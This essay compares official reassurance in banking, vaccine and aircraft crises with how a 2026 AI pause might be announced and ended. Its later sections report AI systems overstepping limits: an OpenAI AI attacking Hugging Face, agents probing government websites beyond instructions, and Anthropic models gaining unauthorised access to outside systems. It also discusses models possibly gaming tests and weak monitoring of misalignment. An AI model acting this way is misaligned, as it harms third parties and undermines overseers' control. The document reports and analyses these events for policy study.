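Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication*, found in survey data that trust in an organisation depended on how people rated its knowledge and expertise, its openness and honesty, and its concern and care. They also found that defying a negative stereotype was key to improving trust. A regulator with a reputation for protecting industry would gain more trust by stopping a product than by issuing another statement about its expertise. Because these are survey correlations, people who already trusted an organisation may have given it high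 marks for everything.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has turned ideas like these into instructions for officials. CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* tells them not to "over reassure", to admit what they do not know, to explain how they will find out, and to warn people about bad outcomes in advance. It also tells them to stop trying to prevent panic, which it says is less common than people imagine and comes from mixed messages rather than bad news. CDC's *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2018) also lists public power struggles and releasing information late as mistakes. Waters's training slides, *Psychology of a Crisis*, advise officials to promise less than they deliver and to bring in outsiders who can vouch for them.

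Judged by the CDC's checklist, Roosevelt's chat was mixed. He told people what to do, explained the process, warned of losses and thanked them for their patience. But he also told depositors in state banks that they had no occasion to worry and called some people's demands hysterical, which is close to what the checklist forbids. The chat seems to have worked anyway. Either he was lucky, or the rule against reassuring too much matters less when the official can make his forecast come true.

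The guidance is professional advice, and only parts of it have good experimental support. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), Gretton and Mastroianni, who work for the Canadian government, review the experiments on admitting uncertainty and conclude that officials can often do it without losing trust. The most relevant experiment, by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, gave people either a confident or an uncertain message about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then told them the vaccines worked less well than stated. The uncertain message did not necessarily reduce trust at first, and people who had read it lost less trust after the bad news than people who had read the confident one.

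Other results are less encouraging. In a Spanish experiment about an imaginary flu outbreak, people trusted the health ministry less when it expressed uncertainty, even if it explained that uncertainty was normal. Disagreement between experts usually reduces trust too, and a vague verbal warning can damage it more than a numerical range. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues, 2021) notes that, according to the CDC's own guidance, uncertainty can increase fear and make people feel helpless. An official who admits uncertainty may therefore face the drawbacks immediately and benefit only if he later turns out to be wrong, which was a risk for Roosevelt because he needed people to act the next morning.

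### Four modern cases

Strictly speaking, only the vaccine and the aircraft were shut down, since Northern Rock and the large American banks of 2009 stayed open. But in all four cases, officials had to persuade people to return to, or stay with, something that had frightened them.

| Case | Assurance | What stood behind it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 14 September 2007 | "solvent, exceeds its regulatory capital requirement and has a good quality loan book" | A Bank of England loan and partial deposit insurance | Queued to withdraw |
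| Northern Rock, 17 September 2007 | The government would "guarantee all the existing deposits" | The Treasury | Stopped queuing within about a day |
| US stress tests, February to May 2009 | The government "stands firmly behind the banking system" | Published results and an offer of public capital | Private investors supplied most of the missing capital |
| Johnson and Johnson vaccine, 13 to 23 April 2021 | "known and potential benefits" outweigh "known and potential risks" for adults | A safety review and plentiful supplies of other vaccines | Worried more about side effects; studies disagree about vaccination |
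| Boeing 737 MAX, 18 November 2020 | The head of the regulator was "100% comfortable" with his family flying on it | Redesign, new pilot training and inspections | Told pollsters they would avoid it, but airlines went on filling and ordering it |

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that borrowed most of its money from financial markets instead of savers, and lending in those markets all but stopped in August 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, confirmed the loan the next morning and vouched for Northern Rock in the words quoted above. Savers queued outside its branches that day, on Saturday and on Monday.

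The authorities were making nearly the same argument as Roosevelt, that a sound bank was short of cash and the central bank would supply it. But deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. Someone who left £50,000 in the bank stood to lose £18,300 if the supervisor was wrong, while queuing to withdraw it would take an afternoon, so she had reason to queue even if she thought the supervisor was being honest.

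Many savers also first learned of the trouble from the announcement of the loan, much as depositors had from the published RFC loans in early 1933. Only two days earlier, Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, had published a warning that rescuing banks encourages them to take risks. His point about future banks was reasonable, but savers could fairly wonder how firmly he would support this one.

Alistair Darling, the Chancellor, announced the guarantee late on Monday, and the queues soon disappeared. This is unusually good evidence because the bank, its supervisor and its central bank loan were the same on Tuesday as on Monday, and the main change was who would bear the loss.

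The guarantee did much less for Northern Rock itself. Darling's wording covered "existing" deposits, and the Treasury had to clarify and extend it over the following weeks. The bank's retail deposits fell from about £24 billion in June to between £10 billion and £11 billion at the end of the year, and most of the fall came after the queues had gone. The economist Hyun Song Shin, who studied the collapse, stressed that professional lenders had abandoned the bank before any saver queued. A promise to savers could not bring those lenders back, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

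### The American stress tests

By early 2009 investors feared that some of the biggest American banks were insolvent. On 10 February Timothy Geithner, the Treasury Secretary, announced that supervisors would estimate how much each bank would lose if the recession deepened. They examined 19 companies that held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and on 7 May the Federal Reserve published each company's results by name.

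The news was bad enough to be believable. In the harsher scenario the companies would lose about $600 billion over two years, and ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. The ten had until November to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not get from private investors. All but GMAC, a car-finance company, managed without new public money.

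In 2009 supervisors told investors how large each bank's shortfall was and how the bank would fill it. This was more open than anything Roosevelt's officials attempted, since they kept their classifications secret. The economists Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied share prices around the 2009 announcement and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short but were surprised by some of the published amounts.

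The tests were still less reliable than they looked. The harsher scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009, but the actual figure was 9.3 percent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that banks had bargained with the Federal Reserve before the results were published, and that some had obtained much smaller shortfalls as a result. The Treasury's offer could reassure even investors who knew this, because it covered the banks if the estimates were too optimistic.

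European supervisors published bank stress tests in July 2010 without a comparable common fund. Only seven of 91 banks failed the tests, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the country needed a rescue within months. Publishing the results did little good because they were implausible and nobody had promised to pay for mistakes.

The tests' effect on the American recovery is harder to measure. Bank shares had reached their lowest point in early March, two months before the results, and the Federal Reserve greatly expanded its bond purchases later that month. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, later called the tests a critical turning point, but he was not a neutral judge of them.

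### Dangers that confidence cannot remove

In both banking cases, fear was part of the danger, so an official who calmed depositors and lenders helped make his own reassurance true. But public belief in a regulator does not change how often a vaccine causes a blood clot or an aircraft sensor fails.

Officials can protect depositors by saying that a sound bank is safe, but if they say the same of a faulty aircraft, more people will board it. A guarantee is also much less useful for an aircraft, because money can replace a lost deposit but cannot bring back a dead passenger. Officials have to show that they have found the fault, repaired it or measured how rare it is.

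Public confidence is also better evidence of success for banks than for aircraft. A bank run is over when depositors stop queuing, but full aircraft show only that passengers believe the regulator, which they may do even if the aircraft are unsafe.

People also learn much more slowly whether an official was right about an aircraft than about a bank. If a bank pays every customer for a week, that is good evidence that it can survive a run. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly half a million flights before its grounding, or about one in 250,000. If each flight has a probability *p* of crashing, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Airlines would therefore have to make about 750,000 flights without a crash before the record alone was strong evidence that the repaired aircraft was safer than the old one, and until then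 passengers have to rely on engineers.

The two kinds of danger can occur together. Calming depositors doesn't repair a bank's bad loans, which is why the guarantee ended the queues at Northern Rock without saving the bank. People who refuse a vaccine because of a tiny risk may catch the disease it prevents, so a regulator who frightens them unnecessarily can also do harm.

### The Johnson and Johnson vaccine

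On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of a rare and severe blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses, or fewer than one per million doses. The agencies described the pause as a precaution.

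The pause on the J&J vaccine ended ten days later. The FDA said the decision followed a safety review and two meetings of the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines. By then the agencies had confirmed 15 clotting cases, all in women aged 18 to 59, according to CDC (2021). *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* compared the hospital admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent over six months with the clots it would probably cause. The announcement stressed the agencies' confidence in the vaccine's safety, but Janet Woodcock, who was running the FDA, also said that its benefits outweighed its risks for adults, according to DW's *US health regulators lift pause on J&J vaccine* (2021). Outsiders could check this narrower claim against the published numbers.

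Americans who distrusted the agencies' judgement about clots also had the option of a different vaccine. Fortune (2021) reported that the Johnson and Johnson vaccine made up only 5 percent of the doses given by then, and that the White House said it had ample supplies from Pfizer and Moderna.

Vaccinations fell sharply anyway. The Week's *U.S. vaccinations started dropping during the Johnson & Johnson pause* reported a peak of more than 3.3 million shots a day on 13 April and a later average of 2.02 million, with declines for all three vaccines. Jeff Zients, who coordinated the White House response, insisted that the pause had helped build confidence in how the government oversaw vaccines.

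The harshest estimate of the damage comes from *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis (Kohler, 2022). It uses a model of how new technologies spread to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause. Kohler concludes that the pause reduced first doses by about 1.2 million a week, or 11 million by mid-June, and may have led to as many as 500 deaths from COVID-19. The reduction was similar for every manufacturer, which he takes as a sign that worry about one vaccine spread to the others.

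The estimated effect of the pause depends on the model's prediction of vaccinations without it. By April the keenest people already had their first dose, so a slowdown was coming at some point. If the model's prediction put that slowdown a few weeks too late, the difference would be wrongly attributed to the pause. A similar fall across all manufacturers could reflect spreading fear, but it could also reflect a shortage of willing people.

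Surveys mostly found smaller effects. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed 89,083 internet users between 30 March and 13 May. Among the unvaccinated, the share who were hesitant or opposed was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off.

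This is less alarming than it looks, because the hesitant share of the unvaccinated rises as willing people get their vaccine, even if nobody changes their mind. A rough correction, made by combining the survey's figures, puts hesitant people at about 42 percent of all respondents before the pause, 43 percent during it and 40 percent afterwards. That makes a large national effect unlikely, although only 5 to 7 percent of the people who came across the surveys agreed to take part.

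Latino, Asian and Native American respondents reacted more strongly. Their hesitancy had been falling, but it rose during the pause before levelling off. The changing make-up of the unvaccinated group cannot easily explain this reversal. The respondents whom the pause had made less willing were also less inclined to have any of the vaccines, which gives some support to Kohler's idea that fear spreads.

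Interviewing the same people twice avoids the problem of a changing group. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports on second interviews with 1,143 unvaccinated people, held between 17 and 19 April. Their attitudes were stable, with a modest shift in favour of vaccination. The same project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (COVID States Project, 2021) likewise reports no effect on overall trends in people's intentions. But the vaccine was still suspended during the second interviews, so they measure how people responded to the halt, not to the assurance that ended it.

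That assurance seems to have done little for confidence in the vaccine itself. Polling by KFF, a health policy organisation, found no significant change in views of the vaccine's safety after the pause ended. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) draws on a large Census Bureau survey. The summary of it in Harvard CHDS's *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* reports a significant increase in concern about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines after the suspension. People can worry more about side effects and still get vaccinated.

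*Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) found gaps in unvaccinated adults' understanding of the CDC's messages. Of the 30 people in Salmon and colleagues' sample who received the Johnson and Johnson vaccine after the pause, about a fifth said nobody had told them about the risk of clots.

Europe offers a better comparison, because some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared changes in vaccination in the two groups. According to a PLOS Blogs review, *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, vaccination fell slightly more in the nine countries that paused than in the 19 that did not, but the difference was less than 1 percent and not statistically significant.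 The review covers 12 studies of the two suspended vaccines and finds that the pauses hurt those vaccines but had little or no effect on others.

The European result is about a different vaccine, and Kohler may be right that Americans reacted more strongly. But his estimate is much larger than the survey evidence suggests, so the pause probably explains only a small part of the American slowdown. South Africa shows how much having other vaccines mattered. It had no other vaccine in use when it paused Johnson and Johnson's, so its programme stopped for two weeks as a new wave of infections was starting.

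In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not have another one, because of the same clots. That does not make the agencies' assurance of April 2021 dishonest, since they had disclosed the clots and the alternatives were easier to get by 2022. But anyone who remembered only that the agencies were confident in the vaccine's safety might have felt misled.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

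A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On 12 March the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". China and the European Union had already grounded it, and the FAA did so the next day.

The agency had known more than that statement suggested. After the first crash, its staff had estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. A congressional committee published the analysis in December 2019, and in September 2020 it accused the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. The public therefore had good reason to doubt the FAA when it next called the aircraft safe.

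The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again after 20 months. Boeing had rewritten the flight-control software that had forced both crashed aircraft into a dive. The new version compared two sensors instead of relying on one, and pilots could override it. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and the FAA resumed certifying each newly built aircraft itself instead of leaving this to Boeing. Canadian and European regulators carried out their own reviews and did not approve the aircraft's return until January 2021. After the embarrassment of March 2019, their separate approval probably reassured sceptical passengers more than anything the FAA could say.

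Steve Dickson, the FAA's head and a former airline pilot, had flown the aircraft himself that September. His flight was good evidence that he believed in the repair, but it provided almost no evidence that the aircraft was safe, because even the original version crashed only about once in every 250,000 flights.

Many passengers seemed unconvinced. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, 57 percent of Americans said they would be unlikely to fly on a 737 MAX after hearing about its history. Respondents were somewhat more willing to consider it once it had been back in service for six months.

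Polls were a poor guide to whether passengers would fly on the 737 MAX. American Airlines resumed flights with the aircraft on 29 December and let anxious customers change flights. American and other airlines kept adding 737 MAX flights through 2021, which they probably would not have done if half their passengers had refused to board. Ryanair ordered 75 more of the aircraft within weeks of the FAA's decision, and United ordered 200 the following June.

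The figures are difficult to interpret, though. Air travel had collapsed in the pandemic and recovered as people were vaccinated, so total passenger numbers are weak evidence of trust in one model, especially as many travellers never check what they are flying on. Boeing also had strong reasons to offer discounts. Chinese airlines, whose regulator had been among the first to ground the aircraft, did not fly it commercially again until January 2023.

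In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks. The cause was a manufacturing error unrelated to the software fault whose repair the FAA had vouched for in 2020. Passengers had taken that assurance to mean the whole aircraft was safe.

### Which conditions recur

Across the four cases, reassurance was more believable when officials had already done something they would have preferred to avoid. The British government took on a bank's losses, American supervisors published embarrassing figures, and the CDC and FDA interrupted a vaccination campaign because of six cases. A regulator that stops a product early shows that it is willing to report problems, so people have more reason to listen when it says the product can return. The FAA had no such record because it had waited for almost everyone else to act.

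The support also had to match what people feared. Savers at Northern Rock feared losing money, so an offer of money satisfied them. The agencies could not compensate anyone for a fatal clot, but they could offer a different vaccine. Airline passengers mostly had to accept the repair or choose another flight.

Openness had different effects in these cases. News of a central bank loan started the queues at Northern Rock, while news of a $75 billion shortfall seems to have calmed American investors in 2009. The most likely reason is that the American announcement included a remedy, while British savers had to wait three days for one. Openness about clots probably protected trust in vaccination as a whole, but many people never trusted the vaccine involved again.

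This last pattern resembles what happened to the American banks that reopened late in 1933 and to Northern Rock, which lost more than half its retail deposits although no queues formed at most other British banks. Officials can restore confidence in a system and still leave the suspended product or institution worse off. People who can easily switch to a rival have little reason to return, even if they believe the assurance.

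## What would have to be explained when an AI pause begins?

Roosevelt explained the bank closure on the radio six days after ordering it, and his listeners had known for weeks that something was wrong. An AI pause is a temporary halt, whether ordered or agreed, to training or deploying the most capable AI systems. Whoever announced one would have to explain it at the start, perhaps to people who had not noticed anything wrong.

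### Who wants a pause

On 6 December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). In September Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and Senator John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill, but Congress had no timetable for voting on either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

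*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals, none yet law, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. She introduced the original in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican (*Congress moves at tech pace*), but he has not formally joined the new version.

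The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a power to order a pause. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would lack most of the new system for judging it. Roosevelt was in a similar position in March 1933, when he closed the banks first and worked out how to inspect them afterwards.

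On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but say that an agreement among rivals to do so breaks antitrust law and makes subscriptions worth less. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies need not wait for one.

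President Trump opposes a slowdown. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of respondents chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

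These answers are about how fast AI is developing. Someone can think it is developing too fast and still be furious when the chatbot she uses at work disappears. The polls are therefore better evidence of support for halting training than for halting services.

### A halt to training

Training produces new models, so when it stops, people can go on using the ones they already have. OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice for safety reasons, and both times the public heard about it late.

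The first pause followed an attack by OpenAI's own AI on the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI described the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second pause came in September, after OpenAI agents searching government websites went beyond their instructions. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

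Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day suspension. That would mean training stopped around 20 September, several days before the pause was announced. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October. For those 22 days, people who relied on its public statements had no reason to think the pause was over, whereas a depositor in 1933 could walk past her bank and see whether it was open.

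In its August announcement, OpenAI named the kind of training it had stopped and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its stated reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's safety rules class as "Critical". It also admitted that it had not been monitoring all the training in which models could use software tools.

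OpenAI did not mention ChatGPT in its announcement, so worried customers had to work out for themselves that it would keep running. The technology site tbreak told its readers in the United Arab Emirates plainly that the pause did not affect the models they were using. OpenAI also set no date for the largest run and gave no test for starting it beyond "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended. It wrote for specialists, using terms such as "activation classifiers", so the text would not have worked as a president's radio address to the public.

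People can also mistake an ordinary business decision for part of a pause. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Around the same time, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) covered both under the label "double-pause" in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Anyone who tried and failed to subscribe that week could easily have assumed that ChatGPT was dangerous.

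### A halt to services

More than a billion people use AI, so closing the services they rely on would be much more like closing the banks. People would notice within minutes and want to know how to get through the day.

A small version of this happened in Italy in 2023. In a privacy dispute, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block rose. Far fewer people depended on ChatGPT then, so a halt in 2026 would probably be more disruptive.

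The table applies the questions Roosevelt answered about the banks to both kinds of pause. The column on services is mostly inferred from what happened in March 1933.

| What people need to know | If training stops | If services stop |
|---|---|---|
| What has stopped | Which kinds of training, at which companies | Which services, in which countries, from what hour |
| What still runs | The AI that people already use | Older models, exempt uses, access to saved work |
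| Why | A model can do harm before its release | A model already in use is more dangerous than its maker or the government believed |
| Who decided | A company, several companies or the government, and under what law | The same, and who can grant exemptions |
| What happens next | When the next report will come, and what must be true before training restarts | The same, and which services will return first |
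| What nobody knows yet | Whether rival models have the same fault | Whether the model has already done harm, and how long repairs will take |

Exemptions, like the food and payroll regulations of 1933, would probably take the most work. A hospital or a power company might need permission to keep a system running, and officials would have to decide who qualified before people started calling. Agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, raise a problem that banks did not, because if one stops halfway through a job, its owner needs to know what it has already sent, bought or deleted.

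Officials would also have to decide whether to announce a pause in advance. Roosevelt gave no notice, because a warning would have started another run on the banks. If criminals are using a model for hacking, a week's notice would let them rush to carry out attacks before the pause. For a slower problem, such as bad medical advice, a few days' notice would let hospitals change their procedures safely.

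Closing one company's service could also spread the trouble to others, as Michigan's bank holiday did. Users who lost one chatbot would move to another within the hour, possibly a less safe one or a model they could download and run themselves. The announcement would therefore have to state whether other services had the same fault.

It is not clear who could give this explanation and be believed. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and could not be trusted to set the rules. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". The President might not be believed either, since Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Roosevelt, by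 contrast, had been President for only eight days when he spoke and had no record on banking to defend.

A government would also have to name the law it was using. Until Congress passes one of the three bills, a president who closed AI services might have to rely on a law as doubtful as the one Roosevelt used, without his large majority in Congress to approve the closure afterwards.

### A plain account of how AI works

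Roosevelt began by correcting the idea that a bank keeps deposits in a vault. Many people probably have a similar misconception about AI, that programmers write a model's behaviour line by line and could find the faulty line if they looked. An official could correct that in about as many words as Roosevelt used:

> A company makes an AI model by starting with a very large set of numbers, giving the model millions of problems, and adjusting the numbers until the answers are good. Nobody writes out in advance what the model will do, and no one can read the numbers and tell you everything it might do, so the company has to test it. The tests cannot cover everything. The AI you used this morning is a finished copy, and it will go on working. We have stopped work on the next one because, even while it is learning, it can run programs and look for ways into other people's computers.

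The last sentence would need the most care because people might not realize that a model could cause harm before its release. Companies now train models partly by letting them attempt real tasks with software tools. OpenAI wrote in August that such training was among its highest-risk work because it can combine advanced abilities with access to sensitive systems and outside networks.

This account is also simplified, because companies keep updating models after release. A long halt to training could eventually delay fixes to the models people already use. If the pause halted services, the official would have to drop the sentence about the finished copy and explain what the tests had missed.

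A bank run becomes less dangerous when the public stays calm, but an AI model does not. Officials who explain AI can show people why stopping is sensible, but they also have to tell them that the experts do not fully understand what they have built.

### What the developers have to believe about each other

The companies' beliefs about each other matter, because each may stop only if it expects the others to stop too. In July senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safety measures were not ready, but later dropped the promise. According to Coinlive, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that such a commitment meant little if competitors carried on.

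In this invented example of the problem, two developers each choose whether to pause. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the first developer, and the second number is its value to the second developer.

| | Second developer pauses | Second developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First developer continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both would prefer to pause together. The worst result for either is to pause alone, since it loses its lead and the danger remains. If the first developer thinks the second will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to pause will therefore continue, even though both would rather pause together.

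Pausing is harder with more rivals. If four rivals decide independently and any one of them can make the pause fail by continuing, the first developer has to be about 90 percent sure that each will pause.

A developer's promise to pause is weak evidence that it will, because it gains if its rival pauses and so would make the promise whether or not it intended to keep it. The same is true of the public agreement among the companies' leaders on 12 September, even if all of them were sincere.

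If getting ahead is so valuable that continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, continuing is always the better choice, however much a developer trusts its rival. A government could change this by penalizing developers that continue. A penalty of 1.5 would make pausing the better choice for a developer that was more than 50 percent sure its rival would pause, and a penalty above 2 would make pausing better whatever the rival did.

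The events of 2026 fit the table only partly. Anthropic called for a global pause in June (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August, when OpenAI had stopped some training, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The table predicts that a company would want everyone to stop while declining to stop alone, but a company that did not much want to stop would say the same. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October put the company's business interests first.

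OpenAI did pause alone, twice. Each halt was short and came just after the company discovered that its training was unsafe, so it had a reason to stop whatever its rivals did. A company that halted for six months or a year would lose far more. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries".

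Governments have the same difficulty. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, and Trump then said he would not slow American companies down. A Chinese official who heard both statements would have little reason to expect an American pause.

The announcement that opens a pause must therefore also address rival companies and foreign governments. Roosevelt was likewise also addressing bankers, who cared more about the new law than about his radio talk. Rivals would need to know who was checking that training had stopped and what would happen to a company that cheated. If several developers announced a halt together, each would know that the others had heard it, just as Roosevelt's listeners knew that others were listening. But a company can restart training without anyone outside seeing it, while depositors could see each other at the bank.

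### Whether alarm helps

An official announcing an AI pause has less reason than Roosevelt did to reassure the public, and alarm has already had some political effect. In September, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Hashim and colleagues think that vague statements from politicians have turned into serious legislation within a few months. The bank closures had a similar effect on Congress in 1933. Officials who play down a real danger may remove the pressure to address it.

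Alarm can also do harm. Frightened customers may abandon useful AI that has nothing wrong with it, as some Americans seem to have turned against other vaccines when the government paused one. Rivals, including foreign governments, can learn from a dramatic account of a new model's abilities that such a model is possible and worth having. People may also stop believing repeated alarms. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, and if nothing visible happens each time, many people will decide that the danger was invented, even if the pauses prevented it. Trump already describes efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

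The case for alarming the public is stronger when a pause stops only AI training, because frightened voters can write to their senators but cannot set off anything like a bank run. When services stop, fear is more likely to send people to worse substitutes, so they need practical instructions first. These are inferences from cases involving banks and vaccines, and an AI emergency might unfold differently.

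In either case, the official has to describe the danger as seriously as the evidence warrants. If he plays it down to keep people calm, they will reasonably ask why he ordered an expensive pause.

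## What would make the announced end of an AI pause believable?

An official who justifies an AI pause by warning of a grave danger will later have to explain what has changed. On 12 March 1933 Roosevelt could point to inspections, licences, a timetable and a new supply of currency, none of which had existed a week earlier. An AI pause could end with a counterpart to each of these, but the counterparts would be less suited to their roles, starting with the inspections.

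### Examining the developers

Bank inspectors in 1933 had too little time, but they had a definition of a solvent bank, whereas AI examiners have no definition of a safe model. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI systems before the science can support it.

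The closest thing so far to an inspector's verdict comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence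 suggested.

An assurance that models are too limited to do serious harm would be a poor basis for ending a pause. It would be like an inspector passing a bank because it was too small to hurt many people if it failed. A government would probably order a pause because models were becoming more capable, and the assurance would no longer hold once a company trained a stronger model.

The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither. METR had much more access for a second assessment in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence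 METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside examiners can make a company's account more accurate. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August it found a fourth while collecting transcripts to show METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other case as serious. If an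 official had relied on Anthropic's count to announce the end of a pause on 30 July, the announcement would have left out the fourth incident.

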